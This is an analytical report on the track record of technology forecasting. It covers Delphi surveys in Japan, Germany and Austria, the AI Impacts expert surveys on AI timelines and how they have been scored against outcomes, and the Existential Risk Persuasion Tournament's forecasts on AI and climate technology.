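A list of missed dates can't easily separate the three explanations, because all three make events appear to come later than forecast. Britain also stopped making such forecasts. Its next round of foresight had no Delphi survey and put more weight on encouraging people to think ahead, as the German research institute ITAS noted in *Review and Analysis of National Foresight* (2003). Britain made this decision before Brandes's 2006 check, so the poor results played no part in it.

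### Specialists compared with other respondents

Comparing groups who answered the same questions gives a better clue to why respondents predicted early dates. *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (Tichy, 2002) compares such groups in a German survey from 1993 and an Austrian one from 1998.

The German survey was nearly a copy of Japan's fifth. *Development and Perspectives of Foresight in Germany* describes how the organizers translated most of the 1,150 Japanese topics. They asked participants how important each topic was, when it would be realized, what the main obstacles were, and how much they knew about it. The Austrian organizers instead chose seven fields in which a small country might lead, such as organic food and technology for the elderly. According to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *delphi austria*, 1,127 experts from science, business, government and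 user groups judged nearly 300 innovations for the following fifteen years.

Tichy found that respondents who rated their own knowledge more highly were more optimistic. Among those who gave themselves the top rating, people in business had a stronger optimism bias than people in universities or government. Optimism was greatest about whether an innovation would be realized, how innovative it was, and the prospects for leadership in exploiting it commercially. Tichy attributes this to the experts' personal involvement and to their underestimating how hard it is to make an innovation work in practice and get people to adopt it.

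The bias was larger for the least pioneering innovations and for organizational ones, which fits the explanation about diffusion rather well. When a technology is nearly ready, most of the remaining risk is that people won't use it, and an organizational innovation consists largely of people changing how they work. The Austrian experts as a whole were ambivalent about organizational innovations and somewhat doubtful that they could succeed.

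These results measure how specialists' answers differed from other respondents', not how accurate either group was. If specialists expect a technology in 2005 and other respondents expect it in 2010, the specialists are five years more optimistic regardless of the outcome. Their error is larger than the other respondents' if the technology arrives in 2012, but smaller if it arrives in 2006. Tichy's results could therefore mean that specialists were too optimistic or that other respondents were too pessimistic.

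Japan's experience with the same topics provides an indirect check on the German forecasts. *Japanese and German Technology Forecast Survey (Mini-Delphi)*, a summary of a later joint survey by Satoh, Taguchi and Kuwabara, describes the 1993 German survey as identical to the Japanese one. It reports that the two countries' forecast dates differed little, although their views of which technologies mattered sometimes differed a lot. According to the Institute for Future Technology's figures, the Japanese dates were much too early if only fully realized topics count, but about right or even cautious if partly realized ones count as well.

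Specialists who gave even earlier dates would have been further off on the strict count, but may have been closer than everyone else on the lenient one. The case for calling their optimism a bias is therefore much stronger when they are forecasting a technology's full arrival.

Strategic answering could also explain part of Tichy's pattern, because the Austrian survey affected funding. It led directly to a new support programme for cleaner production, and when Austria set up a scheme for research centers, most of the winning proposals were in fields the survey had identified as promising. Respondents who guessed that this might happen had a reason to talk up their own field. But if they were mainly seeking research grants, university researchers should arguably have shown the stronger bias, and Tichy found it among business respondents. This points more towards honest enthusiasm, although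 firms also want subsidies and have reasons to say that the products they sell are imminent.

Japan's organizers later tried to measure how much experts favor their own fields. In NISTEP's *The 8th Science and Technology Foresight Survey Summary* (2005), 2,286 people rated the benefits of research areas in their own field, and 2,001 rated areas outside it. The insiders generally gave higher ratings, and did so in every case where the groups differed by two points or more on a ten-point scale. The gaps were large for planetary exploration and knowledge management, but such large gaps were rare for benefits more than ten years ahead. The groups hardly differed on how Japanese research compared with other countries', so the insiders seem to have overrated the value of their subjects more than Japan's skill in them.

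NISTEP then adjusted the insiders' final ratings with the formula

corrected rating = second-round insider rating × (⅔ × A + ⅓ × B) / A

where A is the insiders' first-round rating and B is the outsiders' rating. If insiders gave an area 9 in both rounds and outsiders gave it 6, the corrected rating is 8. Of the 64 areas that ranked highest before the correction, 54 still did afterwards, though the number of leading areas in space and ocean research fell by half. The stability is partly a product of the formula, which gives insiders two thirds of the weight. NISTEP also asked outsiders only about benefits and research standing, so the exercise does not reveal whether insiders gave earlier dates.

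### Would a panel of specialists be more reliable?

Kondo and Hiromatsu's *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology as Influenced by the Expertise* (1997) seems at first to contradict Tichy. They analyzed Japan's fifth survey, whose respondents included specialists and people with less expertise, and concluded that surveying only experts would make it more reliable. The German survey reused most of that survey's topics, so differences in subject matter are unlikely to explain the disagreement.

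Kondo and Hiromatsu published their paper in 1997, only about five years after a survey with very few short-term topics. Hardly any of the forecast dates had passed by then, so they can't have based their conclusion mainly on which dates proved right.

In statistics, a measurement is reliable if repeating it gives much the same answer, so a biased measurement can still be reliable. Suppose three specialists expect a technology in 2004, 2005 and 2006, three people from a mixed group expect it in 2002, 2008 and 2015, and it arrives in 2009. The specialists agree much more closely, and another three specialists would probably give similar dates, but the specialists' median is four years early, compared with one year for the mixed group.

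*An Analysis of the Reliability of Technology Forecasting Outcomes* (Yoon and Lee, 1998), a Korean study, used "reliability" to mean consistency. It found that the answers in a survey of industrial technology were consistent, and that the more expert panelists were more confident in their answers. Neither result is evidence about accuracy, since a group can confidently agree on a date that is much too early.

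The design of a questionnaire can affect how closely the answers agree. In Japan's eighth survey, the range covering the middle half of the answers shrank by about a third between rounds, more than in the previous survey. NISTEP thought one reason might be that the new form offered ten-year instead of five-year bands for distant dates. Another possible reason was that asking for separate dates for technical realization and use in society had made the questions easier to answer.

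The second round appears to have tempered some of the more optimistic forecasts. No median date for technical realization moved earlier by more than 1.3 years, while some moved later by as much as 7.3 years. The median for general-purpose quantum computing, for example, moved from 2024 to 2030. Experts may have become more cautious after seeing their colleagues' answers. But about 16 percent of first-round respondents did not return for the second, and the medians would also have moved later if optimists were more likely to drop out.

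Tichy's findings are compatible with those of Kondo and Hiromatsu, because specialists can agree with one another more closely than a mixed group does and still give dates that are too early. But the two papers conflict on whom to invite. Tichy accepts self-rating as a way to choose experts but recommends a mixture of people with different levels of knowledge, kinds of expertise and employers. That seems the better advice for forecasts of widespread use, because much of the delay arises outside the specialists' field. The case for an expert-only panel is stronger when the question is only whether something can be built.

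A researcher could use the fifth Japanese survey to test this directly, even though its assessors did not record the years in which topics came true. The researcher would need the original answers, divided by self-rated expertise, to find topics where the specialists and the other respondents gave dates on opposite sides of 2009. If the specialists said 2006 and the others said 2012, the topic would count for the specialists if it had come true by the end of 2009 and for the others if it had not. The researcher would first have to decide whether to count the many topics that the assessors marked as partly realized as having come true.

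## Surveys of AI researchers since 2016

Some of the most widely quoted AI forecasts come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has run in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace led all four rounds, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She and her colleagues ask researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues when machines will be able to do various things. Many of the questions have stayed the same since 2016, so readers can compare the rounds and check the oldest forecasts against events.

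| Round | People invited | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | Authors at two conferences, NIPS and ICML, in 2015 | 352 | 21% |
| June–August 2022 | A random half of the authors at the same two conferences in 2021 | 738 | 17% |
| October 2023 | Authors at six leading venues in 2022 | 2,778 | 15% |

The 2024 round had 1,580 respondents. The full title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so the expected dates have presumably moved earlier again. The 2023 round remains the largest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of forecasting methods, still relied on the 2023 round's dates in April 2026.

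With response rates this low, the people who reply could differ from those who don't. In 2023 Grace and colleagues looked up the public profiles of random samples of both groups. The share working in industry was 61 percent as large among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to reply. The dates people gave did not differ significantly by citation count, but they did differ by where people had studied. In 2016 respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected machines to outdo people at every task in 30 years, while those with undergraduate degrees from North America expected it in 74. In 2023 the Asian group's forecast was 11 years earlier than that of all other respondents combined.

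Only 7.6 percent of the 2023 respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when such machines would arrive. This eases concerns about bias, since the survey evidently did not attract mainly people with an agenda. It also means that most of the respondents, although they know how to build AI systems, had spent little time on the question.

All the questions about dates concern feasibility. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to". Nobody has to build it, so a forecast can come true without anybody noticing.

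### Every task or every job

The organizers ask about general human-level ability in two ways. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) arrives when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, without human help. *Full automation of labor* (FAOL) arrives when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. The organizers assign the two questions at random, and in 2023 they received usable answers from 1,714 people about HLMI and 774 about FAOL.

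The HLMI definition is deliberately demanding. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, an earlier survey had asked only for a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) puts the median dates from previous surveys of this kind between 2035 and 2050. The dates from the newer series are these:

| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
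|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The expected date for HLMI changed little between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the next round, about 14 months later. OpenAI launched ChatGPT between those two rounds. The first announcement of the 2022 figures, *2022 ai expert survey results*, gave the HLMI date as 2059, which the organizers later revised by a year, and described the timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016. The wait had fallen from 45 years to 37, but six years of that drop came from the time that had passed since the 2016 survey.

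In 2023 the date for FAOL was 2116, 69 years later than the 2047 date for HLMI. This gap is not a forecast of deployment lag, because FAOL requires only that "machines could be built" to do each job better and more cheaply, and respondents to both questions were instructed to think of feasibility, not adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mistakenly describes FAOL as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability. It would also be strange for a deployment lag to vary as much as this gap did, from 77 years in 2016 to 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023.

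AI Impacts notes that HLMI logically cannot come before FAOL, because jobs consist of tasks and machines that can do every task can do every job. If anything, FAOL should come first, since machines might still fail at some task that nobody is paid for. Yet among researchers asked in 2016 for the chance of arrival within 20 years, the median answer was 10 percent for HLMI and 0.01 percent for FAOL.

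Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. One difference between the questions is that only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. For this to delay FAOL by 69 years, respondents would have to consider a collapse of science very likely. In their January 2024 preprint, they also suggest that people may think of jobs, but not tasks, as involving physical work, or that some respondents may have taken FAOL to mean adoption despite the wording. The later journal version omits the explanation about adoption.

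The answers about single occupations count against both of those explanations as the main cause. Before estimating when FAOL will arrive, respondents estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers will be automated, and then do the same for a job they expect to be among the last automated. In 2016 the median for AI researchers was 50 years, already later than the 40 years that the other group gave for every task. AI research involves little physical work, and a laboratory would be unlikely to leave idle a machine that did it better and more cheaply than its staff. The 2023 answers showed the same pattern for a single task, with respondents giving 27 years for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics but 24 years for HLMI, which includes it.

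The most likely explanation is that people give later dates when they consider a specific hard case than when they think about "every task" in the abstract. Naming the last job to be automated probably strengthens the effect, because respondents then have a distant date in mind just before the FAOL question. Even then, the answers are slightly inconsistent, since the 2016 medians put automation of the last job 100 years away and automation of all jobs 90 years away.

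It is unclear which group is closer to the truth. People who consider specific obstacles may be more realistic, or they may dwell on difficulties that general progress would remove all at once. Anyone who quotes 2047 as the view of AI researchers should at least add that a random part of the same panel gave 2116 when asked a nearly equivalent question. Neither date is a forecast of when machines will actually be doing the work.

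### How the question and the arithmetic move the date

A typing error in the 2016 survey allowed an unusually direct comparison of two question wordings. Half of the respondents received fixed-probabilities questions, which gave a probability and asked for the number of years. The other half received fixed-years questions, which gave a number of years and asked for the probability. The fixed-years questions were supposed to cover 10, 20 and 50 years, but for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) the 50 was mistyped as 40. The first group's median answer was that HLMI had a 50 percent chance of arriving within 40 years. The second group's median answer for the same period was 30 percent.

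In 2023 the difference was larger. The panel gave a 50 percent chance of HLMI within 17 years (by 2040) on the fixed-probabilities form and within 34 years (by 2057) on the fixed-years form. The published date of 2047 combines the two forms, which the organizers weight equally because nobody knows which is more accurate.

The wording also affects near-term forecasts. The 2016 respondents estimated when AI would be able to do 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and transcribing speech. By the median answers on the fixed-probabilities form, 28 of the tasks had at least an even chance of being feasible by 2026, compared with 16 on the fixed-years form and 20 when the organizers combined the two. For writing a history essay that would get high marks in school, the fixed-probabilities group gave a 50 percent chance within seven years, while the fixed-years group gave a 25 percent chance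 within ten.

The combined dates also depend on how the organizers fit a curve to each respondent's three points and average the curves. For the fit they use the gamma distribution, in which the probability of the event arriving around year t is proportional to

t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ)

where k sets the shape of the curve and θ stretches it in time.

The fit matters little when a respondent's answers fall on both sides of 50 percent, but fixed-years answers about FAOL usually don't. The median answers in 2016 were 0 percent within 10 years, 0.01 percent within 20 and 3 percent within 50, so for a typical respondent asked this way, the 50 percent date is extrapolated far beyond their answers.

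Two gamma curves can both pass through 3 percent at 50 years and still reach 50 percent at very different times. With k = 1, which means the same chance every year, the curve reaches 50 percent after about 1,140 years, while with k = 4 it takes about 160. At 20 years, the first curve gives 1.2 percent and the second 0.1 percent, but few people can tell such small probabilities apart. A date of 2138 or 2164 for FAOL therefore depends a good deal on the formula.

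Averaging the curves also gives a different result from taking the median of the dates. Suppose three people put the 50 percent point at 10, 20 and 100 years, so the median is 20 years. If they put the chance of arrival within 20 years at 80, 50 and 5 percent, the average is 45 percent, and the averaged curve reaches 50 percent only after year 20. People who answer "never" lower the average further. If a tenth of the panel gives that answer, the others must average almost 56 percent before the average for the whole panel reaches 50 percent.

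In the 2016 survey, the plain median on the fixed-probabilities form was 40 years for HLMI and 90 for FAOL. The published figures, which were fitted and averaged and include both forms, were 45 and 122. The method therefore raised the HLMI figure by 5 years and the FAOL figure by 32, widening the gap between them from 50 years to 77. Adamczewski (2024) examines fitting and aggregating in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and points out that both steps require judgment.

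The organizers' third method does not ask for a date. Instead, they ask respondents how long they have worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area has covered in that time. An area that covered a quarter of the distance in five years would need another fifteen at the same speed. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, fairly close to the 24 for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This is a rough check, because a typical respondent had only about five years' experience to project from, and reaching human level in one area, such as speech recognition, does not mean reaching it in every area.

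### Scoring 32 milestones in 2023

The forecasts for the 32 narrower tasks can be checked much sooner than a forecast for 2047. In February 2023 Patrick Levermore, of the research group Rethink Priorities, scored them in what he described as a quick exercise, using the medians from the fixed-probabilities form. About six and a half years had passed since the survey. He subtracted one for the year of work in the definition of "feasible", so he compared the probabilities for five and a half years after the survey with what AI systems had publicly done by early 2023.

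Levermore judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks, and thought the true number was probably between 7 and 15. He estimated that the panel had expected about 9. After he corrected two of his verdicts, the panel's Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.25 for answering 50 percent every time.

He also tested whether the panel would have done better with earlier or later dates:

| Dates used | Brier score |
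|---|---|
| 1.5 times as far away | 0.26 |
| 1.2 times as far away | 0.25 |
| As the panel gave them | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times closer | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times closer | 0.29 |

The panel's forecasts were about right overall, neither clearly too optimistic nor clearly too pessimistic. That is a better result than Japanese and British experts achieved on strict counts. The evidence that the researchers knew which tasks would come first is much weaker, as the makeup of the score shows.

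Respondents had been asked when each task would reach a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being achieved. Levermore rounded each task's probability down to the nearest of these levels, and used 10 percent for anything lower. That put one task at 90 percent, seven at 50 percent and the other 24 at 10 percent. The task at 90 percent, winning the World Series of Poker, had been achieved, as had three of the seven at 50 percent. Six of the 24 tasks at 10 percent had also been achieved, including transcribing speech and writing simple Python programs, and these six account for more than two thirds of the total penalty.

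A forecaster who knew nothing about the individual tasks and gave each one a 28 percent chance, because the panel expected 9 of 32, would have scored 0.22, almost as good as the panel. Levermore saw more skill in the panel's forecasts because randomly reassigning its dates among the tasks gave a much worse score of 0.31. But random reassignment is easy to beat, since it attaches confident forecasts to the wrong tasks. He judged that AI had advanced faster than the panel expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

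The score also depends on debatable verdicts. Levermore marked the history essay as not yet achieved. A British history teacher gave a ChatGPT essay on whaling 5 out of 9, a solid pass but not a high grade. Counting the history essay as achieved would have raised the panel's score to 0.24.

A deeper problem is that Levermore could only count what laboratories had done in public, while the panel had forecast what they could do if they chose to. He recognized that this probably made his count too low. The panel gave a 90 percent chance that a machine would beat the best human players at new levels of the video game Angry Birds within six years. Levermore found that none had, but this could mean either that researchers overestimated the technology or that the leading laboratories never put a year of work into the game.

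The writer Scott Alexander doubted the panel for a different reason, which was that the 2022 respondents gave future dates for things AI had already done. The organizers had kept all the old tasks, whether or not they thought machines had achieved them. Grace and colleagues report that 15 of 18 tasks they compared with the 2016 survey had later dates in the newer rounds, even though AI had improved a great deal in between.

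Part of this comes from the form of the question. Respondents were asked how many years it would take until a task was feasible, or how likely it was to be feasible within the next ten years. The gamma curves fitted to their answers start at zero, so the combined date could never lie in the past. Some respondents may also have applied a stricter standard than Alexander did. But researchers who knew a task had already been done could have answered "0 years" or "100 percent", and if most had, the combined dates would have been close to the present. Many AI researchers seem not to follow what has been achieved outside their own area, which makes it harder for them to predict what comes next.

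### The ten-year forecasts fall due

The first deadline for the fixed-years answers from 2016 came in mid-2026. The table below is this report's own tally of seven tasks with a reasonably clear outcome. The percentages are the median chances the 2016 panel gave that each task would be feasible within ten years.

| Task | Chance given in 2016 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 70% | Achieved by February 2023 |
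| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 65% | Achieved by February 2023 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert, using the web | 50% | Achieved by February 2023 |
| Write readable Python code for simple algorithms such as sorting | 50% | Achieved by February 2023 |
| Give good answers to factual questions that have no settled answer | 40% | Achieved by February 2023 |
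| Write a history essay that would get high marks in school | 25% | Achieved in 2023 |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 5% | Achieved in 2026 |

The first six verdicts are Levermore's, though he gave the sixth only as an opinion. He thought that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, met the standard for the essay.

The verdict on mathematics is based on results that OpenAI published in October and November 2026. Its AI systems found a faster way to multiply large matrices and then proved that no method can do fundamentally better, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so the systems had to discover the theorem as well as prove it. The results came a few months after the June deadline, but they still count because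 they show that OpenAI was less than a year away from achieving them in June.

AI systems accomplished all seven tasks, although the panel's probabilities add up to only about three expected successes. That doesn't show that the panel was too cautious, because a success is far easier to document than a failure. A single demonstration establishes a success, but establishing a failure would require showing that no leading laboratory could have done the task by mid-2027 even if it had tried.

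Judging the forecasts on all 32 tasks is fairer. The ten-year chances add up to 12.9, so the fixed-years group expected about 13 tasks to be feasible by now. Levermore's ten, the essay and the mathematics already make 12, and the other 20 have yet to be judged. Some of those have almost certainly been achieved since 2023, such as translating as well as an untrained bilingual person, which the panel gave a 50 percent chance. The panel gave only a 5 percent chance to matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition, but systems that settle research problems can very likely do that too.

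The fixed-years group therefore looks a little too cautious. The fixed-probabilities group's answers imply that more of the tasks, at least 18, would be feasible by mid-2026. For that to be right, at least six of the remaining 20 would have to be feasible by then. A careful count of how many of those 20 are feasible would be the best evidence so far on which form of question to trust, and so on whether the 2023 panel's date for HLMI should be closer to 2040 or 2057.

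The panel's forecasts were least accurate for mathematics. In 2016 the combined forecast was that AI would take 43 years, until about 2059, to prove publishable theorems. In 2023 respondents still expected this to take 22 years. They expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, a list of famous questions that each carry a million-dollar award. Three years later mathematicians had a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of AI. The survey required a machine to work without further human input, so it is debatable whether this proof counts, but that hardly explains a 24-year difference.

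## A 2022 tournament that forecast both AI and climate technology

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which one pool of forecasters answered questions about both AI and climate technology. The tournament mainly covered dangers that could wipe out humanity, such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and some of its questions run to 2100. But 38 of the 172 questions had come due by mid-2025, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the answers with what happened.

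Of the 169 participants, 80 were *superforecasters*, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics. The other 89 were experts in subjects such as AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biological threats. The institute's results for "domain experts" include only answers from people within their own subject, so the AI and hydrogen experts are different people.

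The tournament had four stages. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organizers next merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and the members debated and forecast again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, far more than a survey takes. Unlike Delphi panelists, they argued with one another directly, and they could win prizes for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

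### AI came early and climate technology late

Both groups underestimated AI. Three of the questions concerned benchmarks, standard tests that let researchers compare AI models. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. A fourth question asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025, when Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, as AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records. These are the probabilities each group had given to the actual results:

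| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold level at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts' 43.5 percent for QuALITY was hardly a mistake, since events given that probability should happen almost half the time. The superforecasters' numbers are harder to excuse. If the four results were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 500 using the experts' probabilities and about 1 in 32,000 using the superforecasters'. But better language models raise scores on many tests at once. If the four results always came together or not at all, the chance of all four would be no lower than that of the Olympiad medal alone, which was 8.6 percent for the experts and 2.3 percent for the superforecasters. The actual chances are between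 these extremes, so the results are strong evidence against the superforecasters' view of AI and moderate evidence against the experts'.

Participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar summarizes the teams' written arguments for expecting advanced AI to arrive late. Some thought current trends could not continue, training data would run short, or the last part of the problem would be the hardest. Others pointed to the poor record of earlier AI forecasts and thought Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was too optimistic about AI.

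Both groups made the opposite error on climate technology. One question was about the cost of green hydrogen, a fuel that producers make by splitting water with renewable electricity, and another was about direct air capture, in which machines remove carbon dioxide from the air.

| Quantity in 2024 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen, per kilogram | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
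| CO₂ removed by direct air capture, in millions of tonnes | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

Hydrogen cost 2.1 times the experts' median forecast and 1.7 times the superforecasters'. For air capture, the experts' median was 60 times the actual amount and the superforecasters' was 32 times. The actual amount, 0.01, is rounded, so the true multiples could be anywhere from a third smaller to twice as large. Even if the amount captured doubled every year after 2024, it would not reach the superforecasters' figure until 2029 or the experts' until about 2030.

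The largest plant, Mammoth in Iceland, opened in 2024. Its owner, Climeworks, aims to capture 36,000 tonnes a year there once it is complete, according to a UN brief (2025). The superforecasters' median forecast would have required about nine plants of that size running at full capacity throughout 2024, and the experts' median about seventeen.

The experts were the more optimistic group in both fields. Tichy had found the same difference between specialists and other respondents in Germany and Austria, but he had no outcomes to show which group was more accurate. In the tournament, the experts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, so a planner can't correct for specialists' optimism by adding a fixed number of years to their dates. Later forecasts of AI benchmark scores were mostly more accurate, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI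 progress?*, though Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, still found that superforecasters underestimated progress more than AI experts did.

### Do panels underrate capability and overrate deployment?

The two kinds of error suggest that panels underestimate what a technology can do and overestimate how fast people will put it to use. A laboratory can set a benchmark record with one good model, without customers or building permits. Removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide takes many machines running for months and somebody to pay for them.

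The tournament can't establish this rule, because all four AI results concern capability and neither climate result does. A fair test would also need forecasts of how many people would be using AI by 2024 and of what a climate technology could do in a demonstration. Without those, the results are equally consistent with panels underrating AI and overrating climate technology at every stage.

Another possibility is that forecasters expect most things to change at a moderate pace. They would then underestimate the speed of fast changes and overestimate the speed of slow ones, whether the question was about a technology's capabilities or its use.

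Hydrogen is an awkward example of overestimated deployment. Green hydrogen was already on sale in 2024. The forecasters misjudged how quickly it would get cheaper, which depends on engineering, electricity prices and how much equipment manufacturers have already built. That is a different mistake from misjudging how many people would buy it at a given price.

Air capture fits the rule better, but its problems were partly technical too. According to Kalyvas (2024), in *Demystifying Carbon Dioxide Removal*, Climeworks acknowledged when it started up Mammoth that such plants are hard to run. The UN brief puts the cost of capture at $100 to $600 a tonne and lists high cost among the main obstacles to expansion. Climate Solutions News reports that developers need plentiful cheap renewable electricity, and that many customers are still running pilots or waiting for more operating data before they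 sign long contracts. Their caution slows deployment, but it is partly a response to a technical problem, because engineers have yet to show them that the machines work reliably.

Announced projects may have encouraged the high forecasts. In November 2024, EFI Foundation's *Direct Air Capture* (2024) counted five commercial-scale plants in operation worldwide and 27 in development. Capacity in operation or development totaled about 15 million tonnes a year, some 1,500 times what plants captured in 2024. A forecaster who discounted a pipeline that size by 95 percent would still have expected 0.75 million tonnes, more than either group did. This is only a guess about the forecasters' reasoning, since they worked two years earlier, with an earlier list of projects.

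Other experts have been just as hopeful about the longer run. In a survey by the Institute for Policy Integrity, the median respondent expected all methods together to remove 5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2075. Respondents expected air capture to supply 15 to 20 percent of that total, or very roughly 750 million to 1 billion tonnes. Air capture removed 10,000 tonnes in 2024, so it would have to grow by about 25 percent a year for half a century to reach that level.

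Comparing different measures of progress within AI is a better test of the rule. A study published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, did this with forecasts from a Metaculus tournament that offered money for accuracy. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, in measures based on research publications and, to a lesser extent, in economic indicators.

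This supports only part of the rule. Computing power is an input to AI research, and a count of papers measures how much researchers write, so neither shows how many people use AI. Economic indicators come closest to measuring use, and the overestimate was smaller for them.

The superforecasters allow a cleaner comparison between the two fields than the experts do, because the same group of 80 answered questions in both. They still erred in opposite directions. On two of the long-run AI questions that Hadshar examines, however, only 27 to 34 of them answered, along with just five AI experts on one question and nine on the other. With so few experts, one or two unusual answers can move the median a long way.

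The next group of questions comes due in 2030 and should allow a better test. One is about the share of electricity from solar and wind, which measures deployment. If that share turns out higher than the forecasters expected, they can't have a general habit of overrating deployment. Other questions cover labor force participation in rich countries and the share of the American economy that comes from software and information services. The use of AI might affect both, but so do many other things.

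### Why simple forecasts were hard to beat

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants' forecasts with two mechanical ones that require no knowledge of the subject. A *no-change forecast* repeats today's value, and a *trend forecast* extends the recent rate of change. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either one.

The participants forecast better than a comparison group of educated members of the public, which scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the gap between the 50th percentile and the 3rd. The institute attributes the success of the mechanical forecasts to the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events, which did not happen, and others were about quantities that moved slowly or kept to their trend.

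When events are rare, a no-change forecast often scores better than even a forecaster who knows the exact odds. Suppose a list contains 20 unrelated events, each with a 2 percent chance of happening. The no-change forecast gives each event 0 percent. There is a 67 percent chance that none of the events happens, in which case the no-change forecast gets a perfect Brier score of 0, while a forecaster who correctly gave each event 2 percent gets a slightly worse score of 0.0004.

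The well-informed forecaster would win over many such lists, but only narrowly, with an average score of 0.0196 against 0.0200 for the no-change forecast. Someone who says 10 percent every time would average 0.026 and lose to the no-change forecast. A forecaster can therefore lose to the no-change forecast on a short list and still be more useful to a government that has to prepare for a nuclear attack, because a forecast of 0 percent gives the government no reason to prepare.

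The participants' errors are harder to excuse for quantities that change slowly. Plants removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and they are unlikely to have removed more in 2022, before Mammoth opened. A forecast of no change would therefore have been wrong by about 0.01 million tonnes at most, while the superforecasters' median was wrong by 0.31 million and the experts' by 0.59 million. A panel forecasting such quantities should start from the present value and the recent trend, and depart from them only for a specific reason, such as a nearly finished plant of known capacity.

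That advice works best over short periods. Something that grows by 25 percent a year is only 56 percent larger after two years, so a no-change forecast is not far off. After twenty years it is 87 times larger, and a no-change forecast is useless. The early part of an S-shaped adoption curve can look almost flat for years, so a two-year test is a poor guide to the accuracy of forecasts about wide deployment.

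No-change forecasts also fail when a capability is improving quickly. In 2022, a no-change forecast for AI would have left every benchmark score where it was and ruled out a gold medal. Extending a trend suits benchmark scores better, but it helps little with the date of a first gold medal, which has no past values to extend. A forecaster could instead extend the trend in AI systems' scores on similar problems.

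Taking the group median improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 84th. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and that difference was not statistically significant. Pooling people's answers would therefore improve a forecast much more than choosing between superforecasters and experts. Even so, there was only weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change forecast, and they did not beat the trend forecast.

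Taking the median reduces errors that differ from person to person, but not errors the group shares. Suppose five people estimate a quantity whose true value is 10, and they answer 4, 7, 9, 12 and 18. They miss by 4 on average, but their median misses by 1. If a shared mistake makes every answer 5 higher, they miss by 5.4 on average and their median misses by 4, so taking the median helps much less. The hydrogen and air capture forecasts in the table were already medians, and most people in each group had evidently made the same mistake.

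### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The organizers also wanted to know whether people who disagreed about the long-run dangers could persuade one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when no result would soon prove them wrong.

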